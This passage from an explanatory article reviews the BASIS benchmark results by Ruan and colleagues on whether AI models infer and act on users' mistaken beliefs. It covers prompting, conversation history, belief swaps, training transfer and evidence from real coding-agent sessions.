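| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 53.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 22.7 | 28.5 |

The guided prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average by 13 points without giving it any new facts about the case, so the model could evidently do more with the user's request than it did by default. Asking it to reason step by step, without mentioning beliefs, produced an average of only 26.0. But the guided prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on cases about personal preferences from 31.9 to 27.5.

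The prompt may have worked partly by hinting that the user was mistaken. Every user in BASIS is mistaken about something, so a model that doubts requests more will tend to score higher, and the benchmark cannot penalise it for doubting a sound one. Suppose that considering beliefs lets a system fix 40% of mistaken requests but makes it spoil 10% of sound ones. If 47 out of 100 requests were mistaken, it would fix about 19 and spoil 5. If only 5 were mistaken, as might be true for a medic who usually knows what she wants, it would fix 2 and spoil nearly 10.

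Ten turns of history raised scores even more than the guided prompt did, and most of the gain came in the first five turns. This suggests that an AI teammate would benefit from keeping the radio traffic before a request. But Ruan and colleagues tested history only with the guided prompt, so these scores do not show how much history would have helped a model that was not considering mental states. The conversations also contain clues about the problem, which a model could use without thinking about the user. And since a language model wrote the conversations to contain enough evidence, real ones may be less informative.

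### Giving the model someone else's beliefs

Changing only the mental states in a case is a stronger test of whether they matter. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the correct belief, the correct background or both, the models' solutions generally improved. When they gave models a belief and background from a different case, the average solution score fell for every model they tested.

The swap helps rule out the possibility that any extra text about a user makes a model more careful. The content of the information mattered, and the ASIST correlations could not provide that kind of evidence. The swap also suggests that acting on a poor inference is risky. An AI teammate that mixed up two people on the radio and attributed Tom's beliefs to the medic might give her worse help than one that attributed no beliefs to her.

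Qwen3.8-27B, one of the six models tested, scored most of the answers against checklists that a language model had written for each case. Human experts who scored 300 sampled answers agreed with it in 83% to 87% of cases, depending on what they were judging. Any bias toward its own style would affect comparisons between models more than comparisons between two prompts for the same model, so the 13-point gain is more reliable than the ranking of the models.

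Ruan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer the user's belief and background before answering, and rewarded it for both correct inferences and its solution. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. Its score on culture rose by nine points, about as much as on the other subjects, even though the training cases covered only education, preferences and software. This is stronger evidence of transfer than most of the training on story tests produced, but it is still limited because the same procedure generated the cases in all four subjects.

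A simpler change, prompting AI systems to consider each other's mental states, also helped them work together when each had only part of the information. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on one such test from 67.4 to 75.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71.5 to 79.2. Both models also improved by four to five points on a second test. The teammates were copies of a language model, which don't get tired or ignore messages they find annoying, so the results are weak evidence of how a rescue crew would respond.

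### Inferring a belief without using it

A model that can say what someone believes when asked may not act on that belief. SimpleToM, a benchmark by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, tests whether models use the beliefs they infer to predict and judge behaviour. BASIS tests whether models also use them to help people. In its separate condition, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 45.6 for describing users' beliefs and 24.4 for solving their problems. The two scores use different checklists, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap precisely. Solutions improved when the prompt made the model connect the two tasks, which is clearer evidence of the gap.

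A model can also solve the problem without fully understanding the user. As Ruan and colleagues added history, solution scores generally rose faster than belief scores. In the guided condition, adding ten turns of history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score by 31 points and its belief score by 14. Similarly, an AI teammate that finds the casualty on a thermal camera can send the stretcher to the right room without working out why the medic named the wrong one. It would still need to know why to prevent her from repeating the mistake.

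The made-up cases don't show how often this problem arises in practice. Ruan and colleagues examined SWE-Chat, a dataset of real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software. They judged about 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or wrong for what the user was trying to achieve. In 89% of these cases, they found direct or strong contextual evidence that the gap or error was related to the user's mental state. For instance, the user had seen only part of the problem or was relying on an assumption.

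The agents recognised the gap and adapted what they did in only 19.1% of these cases. Out of 1,000 instructions, about 470 would have a gap, and the agents would adapt in about 90 of those. In most of the remaining cases, the agents either followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Grouping these two responses may make the agents look worse than they were, because a question is sometimes the best response to a doubtful request. Asking the programmer which environment she is using doesn't solve her problem yet, but it is better than reinstalling the package.
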